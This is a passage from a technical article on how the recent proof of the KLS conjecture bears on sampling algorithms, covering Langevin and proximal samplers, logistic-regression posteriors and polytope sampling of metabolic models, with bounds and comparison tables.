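queries. Its central operation takes about the square root of a classical walk's mixing time, so n²ψ_n² becomes nψ_n. There are about √n stages. Rounding needs about n quantum samples at each stage, which gives the first term. Estimating the product of all the ratios together takes about √n/ε of these operations, which gives the second. The best earlier quantum bound was n³ + n^(9/4)/ε. It relied on the old n³ mixing bound for hit-and-run and so gained nothing from progress on the conjecture.

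Zhang used Letwin's bound, so the final KLS proof removes a factor of (log n)^(1/4) from both terms of the quantum query bound. For ε = 0.01 in 100 dimensions, counting only the powers of n and 1/ε gives about 200,000 quantum queries, compared with 10¹⁰ classical ones. Zhang also proved that any quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of n queries, even for ellipsoids with a known centre.

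## What does the proof mean for sampling in machine learning?

In machine learning, the target is usually a density on all of space, proportional to exp(−V), and a program can compute both V and its gradient. If V is convex, the October theorem bounds the Poincaré constant by 25 times the largest variance in any direction. Most of the recent bounds for gradient-based samplers assume more than convexity and do not contain ψ_n, so the proof does not change them.

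### Where log-concave densities come up

Logistic regression is a standard source of log-concave targets. It predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a list of features a, giving "yes" the probability 1/(1 + e^(−⟨a,θ⟩)), where θ is a vector of coefficients. In a Bayesian analysis, the posterior density of θ is proportional to its prior density times the probability of the observed outcomes. Each "yes" adds log(1 + e^(−⟨a,θ⟩)) to V, and each "no" adds log(1 + e^(⟨a,θ⟩)). Both terms are convex in θ, so a log-concave prior such as a Gaussian gives a log-concave posterior.

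The exponential mechanism, a method from differential privacy, also requires samples of this kind. It fits a model to private data by drawing θ with density proportional to exp(−γF(θ)), where F is the total loss on the data. This density is log-concave when the loss is convex. If changing one person's record changes F by at most Δ everywhere, the output density changes by a factor of at most e^(2γΔ), so the output reveals little about that person. *Subpolynomial-Query Proximal Sampling Beyond Log-Concavity* (Guo, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gopi, Lee and Liu on samplers for this purpose.

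Sampling from log-concave densities can also be an intermediate step in harder problems. Diffusion models, which generate images and other data, learn scores, the gradients of the log-density of the data at various noise levels. In *Fast Score-Based Sampling via Log-Concave Reductions*, Wainwright (2026) uses these scores to reduce sampling to a sequence of strongly log-concave problems.

V is β-smooth if its gradient changes between any two points by at most β times the distance between them, and α-strongly convex if its second derivative is at least α in every direction. The condition number of such a target is κ = β/α. For a Gaussian, 1/α is the largest variance and 1/β the smallest, so κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest.

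### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics moves a point downhill on V while adding noise:

dX = −∇V(X) dt + √2 dW,

where W is Brownian motion. This is the motion of a single particle under the heat flow for μ. Power (2026), in *Geometric Functional Inequalities for Markov Processes*, derives its rate of convergence in a few lines. Let ν_t be the particle's distribution at time t, and let f be the density ratio dν_t/dμ. This ratio changes at the rate Δf − ⟨∇V, ∇f⟩, and integration by parts gives

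d/dt χ²(ν_t) = −2 ∫ |∇f|² dμ ≤ −(2/C_P) · χ²(ν_t).

The inequality is the Poincaré inequality for f, whose variance under μ is exactly the χ²-divergence. Therefore

χ²(ν_t) ≤ e^(−2t/C_P) · χ²(ν_0).

From a 2-warm start, this brings the total variation distance down to 0.01 in a time of at most 3.9 · C_P.

A computer has to take steps of some length h. The simplest version replaces x by

x − h∇V(x) + √(2h) · g,

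where g is a standard Gaussian vector. If h is much larger than 1/β, the point overshoots the bottom of V and can move further away with each step. A time of order C_P therefore takes at least on the order of βC_P steps.

Even with a small step size h, the walk converges to a slightly wrong distribution. For a standard Gaussian target, the variance in each direction converges to 1/(1 − h/2), which is 1.053 for h = 0.1. In 1,000 dimensions, these errors add up to a KL divergence of about 0.67. Reducing the KL divergence to 0.0002, which guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.01, requires an h of about 0.0018.

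The usual remedy is to accept or reject each step with a probability that makes the target exactly stationary. Applying this to the step above gives the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA). Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026) note in *Exact simulation of diffusions and improved algorithms for log-concave sampling* that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a related method in which the point has a velocity, is the standard sampler in popular software such as Stan.

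### The proximal sampler

Yin Tat Lee, Ruoqi Shen and Kevin Tian introduced the proximal sampler in 2021. It has a step size η, and each iteration has two parts:

1. Draw y from the Gaussian centred at x with variance η in every direction.
2. Draw the new x from the density proportional to exp(−V(x) − |x − y|²/(2η)).

In-and-Out is the special case where V is zero on K and infinite outside K. The target is exactly stationary for any η, as it is for In-and-Out.

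Adding the noise in part 1 divides the χ²-divergence by at least 1 + η/C_P, by the same calculation as for In-and-Out. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2022), in *Improved analysis for a proximal algorithm for sampling*, proved that part 2 gains the same factor again. They describe part 2 as a process that removes the noise gradually, and apply the Poincaré inequality at each moment to the target with the remaining noise. After k iterations,

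χ²(ν_k) ≤ χ²(ν_0) / (1 + η/C_P)^(2k).

To reach a divergence of ε, it is enough to take

k = log(χ²(ν_0)/ε) / (2 log(1 + η/C_P)),

which is about (C_P/(2η)) · log(χ²(ν_0)/ε) when η is small compared with C_P. This is the time that Langevin dynamics needs, divided by η.

A larger η means fewer iterations but makes part 2 harder. A simple method for convex V is to find the point x that minimises V(x) + |x − y|²/(2η), propose points from a Gaussian with variance η centred there, and reject some of them to correct the density. This takes at most (1 + βη)^(n/2) proposals on average. In 1,000 dimensions, this bound is about 10¹⁵⁰ for η = 1/β, but less than 1.65 for η = 1/(βn). The method therefore needs the smaller η, and so about n times as many iterations as the formula gives for η = 1/β.

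*Improved dimension dependence of a proximal algorithm for sampling* (Fan, Yuan and Chen, 2023) allows a small error in part 2, so η can be of order 1/(β√n). This gives a bound of κ√n queries, up to logarithmic factors, for strongly log-concave targets.

### What the theorem adds to convexity

If V is α-strongly convex, then C_P ≤ 1/α. This classical bound needs no information about the covariance, but it is useless if the curvature of V approaches zero anywhere. The KLS theorem needs no lower bound on the curvature. With Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan's constant, it gives

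C_P ≤ 25 · ‖Cov(μ)‖

for every convex V. Power interprets the theorem as saying that long directions are the only structural obstacle to fast convergence for log-concave targets.

For a Gaussian, the largest variance and C_P both equal 1/α, so the classical bound is exact and the KLS bound is 25 times too large. In general, the largest variance is at most 1/α, and the KLS bound is better only if the largest variance is less than 1/(25α).

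This can easily happen in logistic regression. Suppose a model has 1,000 coefficients, one for each of 1,000 hospitals, and each hospital reports 100 patients of whom half recovered. The prior for each coefficient is Gaussian with standard deviation 10. The second derivative of V in one coefficient θ is then

25 / cosh²(θ/2) + 0.01.

The second derivative of the negative log posterior is largest at θ = 0, where it is β = 25.01. For large θ it falls toward α = 0.01, the prior's contribution, so the classical bound is C_P ≤ 1/α = 100. But 100 patients determine the coefficient fairly well. Its posterior variance is only 0.0404, which gives a KLS bound of C_P ≤ 1.01.

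The following table gives the number of proximal iterations after which each bound guarantees a total variation error of at most 0.01, with η = 1/β and exact draws in part 2. The last column is for the start that Guo and colleagues recommend, a Gaussian centred at the minimum of V with variance 1/(2β). This start's χ²-divergence from the posterior is about e¹⁴⁶.

| Bound | 2-warm start | Gaussian start |
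|---|---|---|
| C_P ≤ 100, from strong convexity | 9,800 | 190,000 |
| C_LS ≤ 100, from strong convexity | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| C_P ≤ 1.01, from KLS | 101 | 2,000 |
| C_P ≈ 0.0404, calculated directly | 6 | 112 |

From a warm start, the KLS bound reduces the guaranteed number of iterations by a factor of 97. With the simple rejection method for part 2, the 2,000 iterations in the last column become about 1.9 million. Klartag's and Letwin's earlier bounds also imply that, up to a power of log n, C_P depends on the variance and not on 1/α. But their constants are unspecified, so we couldn't use them to calculate a number for the table.

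Chen and colleagues proved in 2022 that convexity alone also guarantees a KL divergence of at most W²/(kη) after k iterations, where W² is the smallest mean squared distance needed to move the starting distribution onto the target. In this example, the theorem guarantees the same accuracy after about 440,000 iterations from the Gaussian start. Because the bound falls only as 1/k, making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many iterations. With a Poincaré inequality, each tenfold reduction adds only a fixed number of iterations.

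The direct calculation in the last row does not use KLS. The hospitals' coefficients are independent under the posterior, and the Poincaré constant C_P of independent coordinates is the largest of their individual constants. For a single coordinate, a theorem by Veysseire, which Power reviews, bounds C_P above by the average of 1/V″ under the posterior. Here that average is about 0.0404, which matches the lower bound from the variance.

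In most regressions the patients share features such as age, which couples the coefficients, so they cannot be treated separately. Veysseire's theorem extends to that case, with the smallest curvature at each point replacing V″, but the average of 1/curvature can be infinite. Even in one dimension, the logistic density e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ))², a possible prior with exponential tails, has α = 0 and an infinite average of 1/V″. Its variance is 3.29, so the KLS bound still gives C_P ≤ 82.

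### The price of a cold start

From a cold start, the logarithm of the initial χ²-divergence is typically of order n, so the Poincaré guarantees grow by a factor of order n. The log-Sobolev guarantee in the table grows much less because it depends on the logarithm of the KL divergence. In the hospital example, the KLS bound on the number of iterations is still lower with 1,000 coefficients, but the log-Sobolev bound is lower with more than about 10,000, even though its constant is 100 times as large.

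KLS cannot supply a log-Sobolev inequality, but a positive answer to a related question would. Pierre Bizeul asked whether C_LS is at most a universal constant times σ² for every log-concave distribution with mean zero whose linear functions satisfy

log E e^(⟨v,X⟩) ≤ σ²|v|²/2 for every vector v.

Bizeul proved a bound that is larger by a factor of √n. According to Power, OpenAI announced a bound without this factor in an October 2026 release of raw research data. For targets with a small σ², such a bound would remove the factor of n from the computation a cold start requires.

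It would not help in the hospitals example. Each posterior density falls off like the prior far from zero, so σ² has to be 100, and C_LS is exactly 100. The log-Sobolev constant depends on the extreme tails, while the Poincaré constant in this example depends on the region where almost all of the probability lies.

### Current bounds on gradient queries

Research on strongly log-concave targets has advanced quickly in 2026 without using the KLS theorem. In August, Chen and colleagues reduced the bound for high-accuracy sampling from κn^(1/2) to κ^(2/3)n^(1/3). They simulate underdamped Langevin dynamics, in which a particle has a velocity that friction and noise gradually change. They accept or reject short pieces of the particle's path rather than single steps.

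In September, OpenAI's mathematics release *Subpolynomial query complexity for well-conditioned log-concave sampling* showed that the number of queries need not grow as a fixed power of n when κ = 2. Guo and colleagues state that if every second derivative of V lies between 1 and 2 and the minimum is known, then for every ν > 0, sampling with a total variation error of 0.1 takes at most C_ν · n^ν queries. The constant C_ν may grow as ν shrinks, and the bound does not count computation between queries.

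The table omits logarithmic factors from the upper bounds that have a fixed power of n. For log-Sobolev targets, κ means β · C_LS. The bounds with n^ν hold for every ν > 0, with a constant that depends on ν.

| Target | Gradient queries | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly log-concave | κ n^(1/2) | None | MALA; Fan and colleagues |
| Strongly log-concave | κ^(2/3) n^(1/3) | None | Chen and colleagues, August 2026 |
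| Strongly log-concave | κ^(1/2) n^(1/4) | Warm start | Accelerated proximal samplers, 2026 |
| Strongly log-concave | n^ν | κ = 2, known minimum, error 0.1 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| Log-Sobolev | κ n^(1/5) | Starting point with a small enough gradient | Gaussian cloud sampler, 2026 |
| Log-Sobolev | κ n^ν | Fixed κ, error and starting gradient | Guo and colleagues, November 2026 |

In 10,000 dimensions, n^(1/2) is 100 and n^(1/5) is about 6.3. The convergence rates in all these results depend on the strong convexity constant α or the log-Sobolev constant C_LS. Strong convexity already bounds the Poincaré constant, C_P ≤ 1/α, so a bound stated in terms of the condition number κ does not depend on the KLS constant ψ_n.

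The new algorithms make better use of the noise in the proximal sampler. The next noisy point y is the sum of the draw x from part 2 and a fresh Gaussian vector. The algorithm can generate y directly without first finding x, and y has a smoother distribution than x. OpenAI's method moves a Gaussian vector along a smooth flow whose velocity is an average of gradients of V. A second flow estimates these averages, and the two procedures call each other to a fixed depth, where simple gradient formulas are accurate enough. Because the flows are smooth, high-order numerical methods can follow them with few queries.

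Guo and colleagues run the whole chain on the noisy points and remove the noise once, at the end. They use an identity from OpenAI's paper: given a noisy value, the distribution of the clean value has the same form as before, with half the Gaussian variance. In 1,000 dimensions, 40 rounds of this reduce the distribution's scale by a factor of about a million. The resulting distribution is so close to Gaussian that the algorithm can sample it directly.

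Zhou and Suzuki (2026), in *Towards the Query Complexity of Sampling under Strong Log-Concavity and Log-Sobolev Inequalities*, proved that the dependence on n cannot disappear altogether. For κ = 2 and an error of 0.1, every algorithm needs at least

exp(c · (log n)^(1/3))

queries for some targets, where c > 0 is a constant. This eventually exceeds every power of log n. With c = 1, however, it overtakes log n itself for good only when n is about 10⁴⁰. Gaussian targets need only about log n queries for a fixed condition number and error, so they are not the hardest strongly log-concave targets. In convex optimisation, by contrast, the number of queries for fixed κ and accuracy does not depend on n at all.

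The proof of the lower bound adds random polynomials with hidden coefficients to a quadratic V. A polynomial of degree p has about nᵖ coefficients, and each query reveals only about n linear combinations of them. Typical samples from the target lie where each polynomial has a particular negative value. An algorithm that makes too few queries cannot find a point where all the polynomials have the right values, so checking these values distinguishes its output from a true sample.

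Zhou and Suzuki also proved that sampling from a log-Sobolev target can require on the order of κ queries, even from a warm start and with a known minimum. So the improvement from κ to √κ that is possible for strongly log-concave targets does not extend to all log-Sobolev targets.

### Where the KLS theorem can enter

Guo and colleagues have a second theorem that assumes only a Poincaré inequality and smoothness, and here the KLS theorem can help. For a starting distribution with log(1 + χ²) ≤ B, with B ≥ 1, the number of queries after the first point is at most

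C_ν · κ · (B + log(8/ε)) · (n + κ + B + 1/ε)^ν,

where κ is now β · C_P. If V is convex, the October theorem gives κ ≤ 25β‖Cov(μ)‖. For a fixed β‖Cov(μ)‖, a fixed error and a B that does not grow with n, the number of queries then grows more slowly than any power of n, without strong convexity. Klartag's 2023 bound would already have given this growth rate, because n^ν absorbs a factor of log n.

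For a Gaussian start centred at the minimum of V, B is at most (n/2) · log(2eκ), so the bound rises to order n^(1+ν). A suitable centre is easier to find when V is convex, because every point where the gradient vanishes is then a global minimum. Guo and colleagues show that without convexity such a point may be useless. They construct targets with a small dip at the origin and nearly all of their probability far away. All the targets satisfy a Poincaré inequality with the same constant, but an algorithm that starts at the dip cannot determine from a fixed number of queries where the probability is.

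Sampling methods that use a velocity depend more weakly on C_P. For convex V, underdamped Langevin dynamics can converge in a time of order √C_P, as the reflected dynamics used for rounding do. The final proof therefore lowers the bound on this time by a factor of √(log n) compared with what Klartag's bound gives.

### Unknown covariances and noisy gradients

Using the KLS bound requires an upper bound on the largest variance. For the hospitals, a formula gives one, but people usually sample from a posterior because they don't know its mean and covariance. Estimating the variance from the sampler's own output is risky, because if the sampler has explored only half of a long direction, the estimate is too small, and so is the number of iterations calculated from it.

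With a good estimate of the covariance, one can round the target, which lowers the bound on C_P to about 25. Rounding also changes β, which has to be measured in the new coordinates. For a Gaussian, β becomes 1 and the target is easy to sample. For other targets, a small region of high curvature can keep β large even after rounding.

Computing the exact gradient of V requires a pass over all the data, so programs that use large data sets often estimate it from a small random batch. Chen, Chewi and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Accuracy Log-Concave Sampling with Stochastic Queries* that the number of queries can still grow only as a power of log(1/ε) if very large errors in the gradient are exponentially rare. If only the variance of the errors is bounded, the best possible number grows as 1/ε.

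For strongly log-concave targets in a fixed dimension, Ou and Wang (2026), in *Tight Sampling Complexity with Stochastic Gradient Oracles in Fixed Dimensions*, give the exact order when the minimum lies within 1/√α of the origin:

log(1 + κ) + s²/(αε),

where s² bounds the variance of the gradient estimate. Once the second term dominates, halving the error takes twice as many queries. A better Poincaré constant would not change this, because the extra queries are needed to average out the noise in the gradients.

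### Targets with several peaks

The KLS inequality can fail badly without log-concavity. For example, an equal mixture of two Gaussians on the line, each with variance 1 and centred at −5 and 5, has variance 26. If the KLS bound applied, the Poincaré constant C_P would be at most 650, but it is more than 100,000 because very little probability lies between the peaks. For the same reason, Langevin dynamics started near one peak rarely crosses to the other.

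Neural network posteriors also generally have several peaks. Suppose a network has two hidden units that compute different things, and swapping them doesn't change the prior density. The swap gives different parameters but the same predictions, so both settings have the same posterior density. If the posterior were log-concave, the average of the two settings would have at least that density. But the two units are identical in the average, so the network may fit the data much worse.

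No algorithm can sample efficiently from all smooth densities of this kind. He and Zhang (2025), in *On the query complexity of sampling from non-log-concave distributions (extended abstract)*, consider β-smooth targets whose mean squared distance from the origin is at most M. They prove that some of these targets require

(βM/(nε))^(cn)

queries for a constant c > 0, which is exponential in the dimension.

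Some targets that are not log-concave are still easy to sample, but the KLS theorem doesn't cover them, so C_P must be bounded another way. Guo and colleagues give the example V(x) = |x|²/2 + 2 cos x₁, which curves downwards at the origin. It differs from a Gaussian's potential by at most 2 everywhere, and this alone implies that C_LS, and hence C_P, is at most e⁴, or about 55, in every dimension.

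The data that diffusion models imitate, such as photographs of many different objects, also tend to form separate clusters. Diffusion samplers start from pure noise and gradually remove it using the learned scores, so they do not have to cross between clusters in the finished data. Their guarantees depend on the quality of the scores rather than on a Poincaré constant for the data. *High-Accuracy Sampling for Diffusion Models and Log-Concave Distributions* presents a diffusion sampler whose number of steps grows only logarithmically with the desired accuracy and depends on the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the number of pixels.

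## Does the proof matter for sampling polytopes in practice?

Most of the convex bodies that people sample in practice are polytopes, sets of points x that satisfy m linear inequalities ⟨a_i, x⟩ ≤ b_i. The KLS proof improves the guarantees for random walks on polytopes by a logarithmic factor, but users of the working packages don't use these guarantees to decide how long to run the walks. The method with the best proven running time uses the inequalities directly, and its bound does not contain ψ_n.

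### Sampling the states of a cell

Models of cell metabolism are a standard source of large polytopes. The unknowns are the rates of the cell's chemical reactions, called fluxes. In a steady state the cell produces each substance as fast as it uses it, which gives linear equations, and each flux has a lower and an upper limit. Biologists sample uniformly from the fluxes that satisfy these constraints to see what the reaction network can do. Recon3D, a model of human metabolism, has 10,600 reactions in one public version. Solving the equations leaves a polytope with 4,861 dimensions and 11,195 inequalities.

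The usual method is coordinate hit-and-run with rounding (CHRR), which Haraldsdóttir, Cousins and colleagues added to a widely used toolbox for such models (*CHRR*, 2017). It finds the ellipsoid of largest volume inside the polytope, changes coordinates to turn it into a ball, and runs coordinate hit-and-run. On 15 models with 24 to 2,430 dimensions, CHRR converged in up to 730 times fewer steps than the older artificial centering hit-and-run, and each step was up to ten times faster. The older method chooses its directions using a running estimate of the centre, and nobody has proved that it converges to the uniform distribution. On two of the models, it had not converged after a billion steps.

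Consecutive points of the walk are close together, so users store only some of them. An earlier rule of thumb was to store one point every 8n² steps. In *Practical sampling of constraint-based models*, Jadebeck, Wiechert and Nöh (2023) measured how the interval affects efficiency. A step changes one coordinate and is fast, but converting a point back into fluxes takes up to about a thousand times as long. Storing every point wastes time on conversions, while waiting too long discards useful points. For metabolic models they recommend an interval of n²/6, which is 48 times shorter than the old rule.

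For Recon3D, the old rule requires 189 million steps per stored point, which take 1.1 hours. With the new rule, four parallel chains each stored 1,000 points in 27 hours.

### Deciding when to stop

Jadebeck and colleagues stopped when two diagnostics passed fixed thresholds. The first, R̂, compares the spread of values within each chain to the spread across all the chains. It is close to 1 if the chains agree, and they required it to be below 1.01. The second is the effective sample size,

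N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)),

where N is the number of stored points and ρ_t is the correlation between values t points apart. If the correlation halves with each point, for example, 1,000 points are worth about 333 independent ones. They required more than 400 for every flux. The Recon3D run reached 726, with an R̂ of about 1.01.

This decision doesn't use any theorem about mixing times. The diagnostics can reveal that a chain has not converged, but, as Haraldsdóttir and colleagues point out, the samples generally can't verify that it has. If all the chains miss the same part of the polytope, they can produce similar but incorrect results.

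The KLS theorem gives the diagnostics some support, at least for an idealised walk in which the point follows heat flow and reflects off the boundary. A function's autocorrelation time is the integral of its autocorrelation over all later times. It is at most C_P, and at least the function's variance divided by its mean squared gradient. For the linear function in the widest direction, that ratio is ‖Cov(μ)‖. Since C_P ≤ 25 · ‖Cov(μ)‖, no function has an autocorrelation time more than 25 times that of the slowest linear function. Fluxes are linear functions, so watching them is a reasonable way to look for bottlenecks.

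This argument does not apply directly to coordinate hit-and-run, and the widest direction may be a combination of fluxes that nobody monitors. The argument also concerns the true autocorrelations, and estimates of these may be poor if the chain has explored only part of the polytope.

### Constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Kook, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling with Riemannian Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in a Constrained Space*, built a sampler that moves along curves. It uses the logarithmic barrier, a function that tends to infinity at the boundary:

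φ(x) = −Σ log(b_i − ⟨a_i, x⟩).

At each step the sampler draws a random velocity, which tends to be small in directions where the boundary is close. It then follows a curve that bends away from the boundary, and accepts or rejects the endpoint to correct for numerical error. Because the curves stay inside the polytope, the steps can be much longer than those of the ball walk.

The sampler also keeps the original equations instead of using them to eliminate variables. Each reaction involves only a few substances, so most coefficients in the equations are zero, and the software can skip them. Eliminating variables would replace many of these zeros with nonzero coefficients.

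The table gives the seconds per effective sample on one processor core, without preprocessing. An asterisk marks runs whose effective sample size was below ten.

| Model | Variables | Dimensions | CHRR | Constrained Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-cell metabolism | 220 | 12 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Recon1 | 3,742 | 932 | 209 | 0.72 |
| Recon2 | 7,440 | 2,430 | 10,445* | 2.6 |
| Recon3D | 13,543 | 5,335 | 29,211* | 31 |
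| ken_18, a linear-programming test | 154,699 | 49,896 | no result | 1,616 |

The paper reports a 1,000-fold speed-up on Recon3D. But CHRR took 29,211 seconds per effective sample and so produced only about three within the one-day limit, which makes the ratio very uncertain. In the later run by Jadebeck and colleagues, CHRR took about 535 core-seconds per effective sample, which would reduce the speed-up to about 17-fold. That comparison is rough too, because they used a faster implementation, another processor and a slightly smaller version of the model. They warn that any comparison with CHRR depends on how often it stores points.

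*PolytopeWalk* (2024) offers four other barrier-based walks as open-source software, also designed for sparse polytopes with more than 100,000 dimensions.

Volume computation has not reached such dimensions. A common test is the Birkhoff polytope, the (k − 1)²-dimensional set of k-by-k matrices with nonnegative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1. Kook and colleagues noted in 2022 that exact computation takes years even at k = 11, or 100 dimensions. Estimates based on hit-and-run went further, but going beyond k = 20, or 361 dimensions, seemed to require too much computation. They expected their sampler to pass that limit. It had already sampled Birkhoff polytopes with about 100,000 dimensions, but estimating volume takes more work because it requires samples from many intermediate distributions.

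### Steps shaped by the barrier

The Dikin walk, which Ravi Kannan and Hariharan Narayanan introduced in 2009, also uses the barrier but moves in straight lines. At a point x, let s_i = b_i − ⟨a_i, x⟩ be the slack in the i-th inequality, and let H(x) be the matrix of second derivatives of φ, which is the sum of a_i a_iᵀ/s_i². The points y with

(y − x)ᵀ H(x) (y − x) ≤ 1

form an ellipsoid around x, which lies inside the polytope because moving to y changes no slack by more than its current value. The walk proposes a point from a smaller copy of this ellipsoid, or from a Gaussian of the same shape. It then accepts or rejects the proposal to allow for the different ellipsoid at the new point.

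On the interval [−1, 1], the ellipsoid centred at 0 extends 0.71 in each direction, but the one centred at 0.99 extends only 0.01. Stretching the interval by a factor of 100 stretches the ellipsoids by the same factor. The walk therefore behaves the same way in any linear coordinates and does not need rounding.

With the logarithmic barrier, the Dikin walk needs about mn iterations from a warm start. Repeating an inequality increases m, and therefore this bound, without changing the polytope. Other barriers avoid this by weighting the inequalities. For one of them, the Lee–Sidford barrier, *Beyond the d^2.5-mixing bound for Dikin walks on polytopes* (Kook, July 2026) reduced the bound from n^2.5 to n^2.25. *On two proofs of d² mixing of weighted Dikin walks* (2026) and *Quadratic mixing for the Lee–Sidford Dikin walk* (2026) then reached n².

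### About m iterations without the KLS theorem

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Polytope Sampling at the Speed of Isoperimetry*, need only about m iterations, up to logarithms, and no warm start. Their October algorithm is a version of the proximal sampler in which the noise depends on the slacks. It has a whole-number parameter τ, and each iteration has two parts:

1. For each inequality, draw τ independent exponential variables with mean 1/s_i and add them up to get γ_i.
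2. Draw the new x from the polytope with density proportional to the product over i of s_i(x)^τ · e^(−γ_i s_i(x)).

The number τ/γ_i approximates the slack s_i, typically with a relative error of at most 1/√τ. Part 2 draws a point whose slacks are consistent with the γ_i. For τ = 100, a slack of 1 typically changes by about 0.1 and a slack of 0.001 by about 0.0001, if the other inequalities allow it. The uniform distribution is exactly stationary, so the algorithm does not need the correction step that limits how far the Dikin walk can move.

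A smaller τ gives longer steps but makes part 2 harder. The Dikin walk's bound corresponds to a τ of about n. Gu and colleagues show that a τ of a constant times log(m/δ) is enough for a total variation error of δ. With that choice, all the slacks usually lie within 50% of τ/γ_i, and a simple accept–reject walk can sample the region where they do. Their proof accounts for the rare cases where a slack falls outside that range.

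The convergence rate comes from a Poincaré inequality that measures gradients relative to the barrier:

Var(f) ≤ 16m · ∫ ∇fᵀ H(x)⁻¹ ∇f dμ.

Both H⁻¹ and the steps are small near the boundary. The proof uses Lovász's 1999 inequality for the cross-ratio distance d_K, which also gave the classical bounds for hit-and-run. If we measure the distance between two points as log(1 + d_K), every convex body has a Cheeger constant of at least ½. Distances measured with the barrier are at most √m times as large, so the Cheeger constant in that metric is at least 1/(2√m). Cheeger's inequality, C_P ≤ 4/h², then gives C_P ≤ 16m. The proof does not use the KLS theorem.

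If the draws in part 2 are exact, each iteration divides the χ²-divergence by at least (1 + 1/(16mτ))². For a cube in 1,000 dimensions, m is 2,000, and a 2-warm start reaches a total variation error of 0.01 within about 125,000τ iterations. The true number is far smaller. The cube's coordinates are independent, so the inequality for a single interval, where m is 2, applies to the whole cube and reduces the bound to about 125τ.

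Each iteration takes about m · n^(ω−1) arithmetic operations, where ω is the exponent of matrix multiplication. Gu and colleagues used the bound ω ≤ 2.372. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) presents a method from OpenAI that lowers this bound to 9/4, so an iteration takes about m · n^1.25 operations in theory. In practice, software usually multiplies matrices in close to n³ operations or exploits sparsity.

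The table adapts the comparison by Gu and colleagues to ω = 9/4. It omits logarithmic factors, and the first three rows include the computation needed for rounding.

| Method | Iterations | Operations per iteration | Total if m is of order n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit-and-run, Lovász and Vempala | n⁴ | mn | n⁶ |
| Ball walk, 2019 | n^4.5 | m on average | n^5.5 |
| Ball walk, Jia and colleagues | n^3.5 | m · n^0.186 on average | n^4.69 |
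| Dikin walk, logarithmic barrier | m · n² | m · n^1.25 | n^5.25 |
| Dikin walk, Lee–Sidford barrier, warm start | n² | m · n^1.25 | n^4.25 |
| Gu and colleagues | m | m · n^1.25 | n^3.25 |

The table's n^3.5 for Jia and colleagues' ball walk stands for n^3.5 · ψ_n², so the final proof removes a factor of log n that the table does not show. Liu and colleagues' new rounding algorithm would lower the number of queries to n³, but at mn operations per query, that still gives a total of n⁵.

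However, rounding is needed only once, and the ball walk then takes about n² steps for each further sample. If each step still takes m operations on average, as in the 2019 version, a further sample takes about n³ operations, slightly fewer than the new algorithm's n^3.25. The partial results on the conjecture matter here, because the 1995 bound on ψ_n would give n⁴.

### A better guarantee for the same program

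Microsoft Research, where one of the proof's authors works, describes the proof as removing "a major theoretical obstacle to understanding the efficiency of randomized algorithms". This is fair for walks such as the ball walk and hit-and-run, whose best bounds contained ψ_n, although the better understanding doesn't make any of these programs run faster. The conjecture was not an obstacle for the barrier methods.

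In 2021, after Chen's nearly constant bound, Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research told Quanta Magazine that in computer science applications "you don't need the full conjecture to get the full impact". Later work has confirmed this for the exponents of n. His remark is less accurate for someone who needs an actual number of steps, because Chen's bound contains an unspecified constant, while the bound C_P ≤ 25 is explicit.

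Practical speedups have come from other changes. Storing points less often made CHRR up to 770 times more efficient on the metabolic models that Jadebeck and colleagues used for tuning, and constrained Hamiltonian Monte Carlo gave a further large improvement on the biggest models. The October proof removes a factor of log n from the 2023 bounds, which is 8.5 for Recon3D, but this does not shorten any run.

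For Recon3D we can compare the theory with an actual run. The four chains took about 16 billion steps to produce 726 effective samples. That is about 22 million steps per effective sample, which is close to n². The proven bound for coordinate hit-and-run is of order n³ · C_P · log(M/ε) if the polytope is isotropic. With C_P = 25, a 2-warm start, a total variation error of 0.01 and every other constant set to one, the bound is about 2 × 10¹³ steps. Each chain in the experiment ran at roughly 40,000 steps per second, so taking that many steps to draw one point would take more than ten years.

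The assumption that the polytope is isotropic is also optimistic. CHRR's rounding guarantees only that the polytope contains a unit ball and lies in a ball of radius n. Under this guarantee, the largest variance, which also multiplies the bound, could be as high as n². A user could estimate the variance from samples, but only after deciding that the samples are good enough.

The bound C_P ≤ 25 therefore replaces one of several unknown factors with a number. For In-and-Out, it gives a complete iteration count, but that count is about two billion in 1,000 dimensions. For the algorithm of Gu and colleagues, the constant 16m was explicit without the KLS theorem, and the constant in τ is still unknown.
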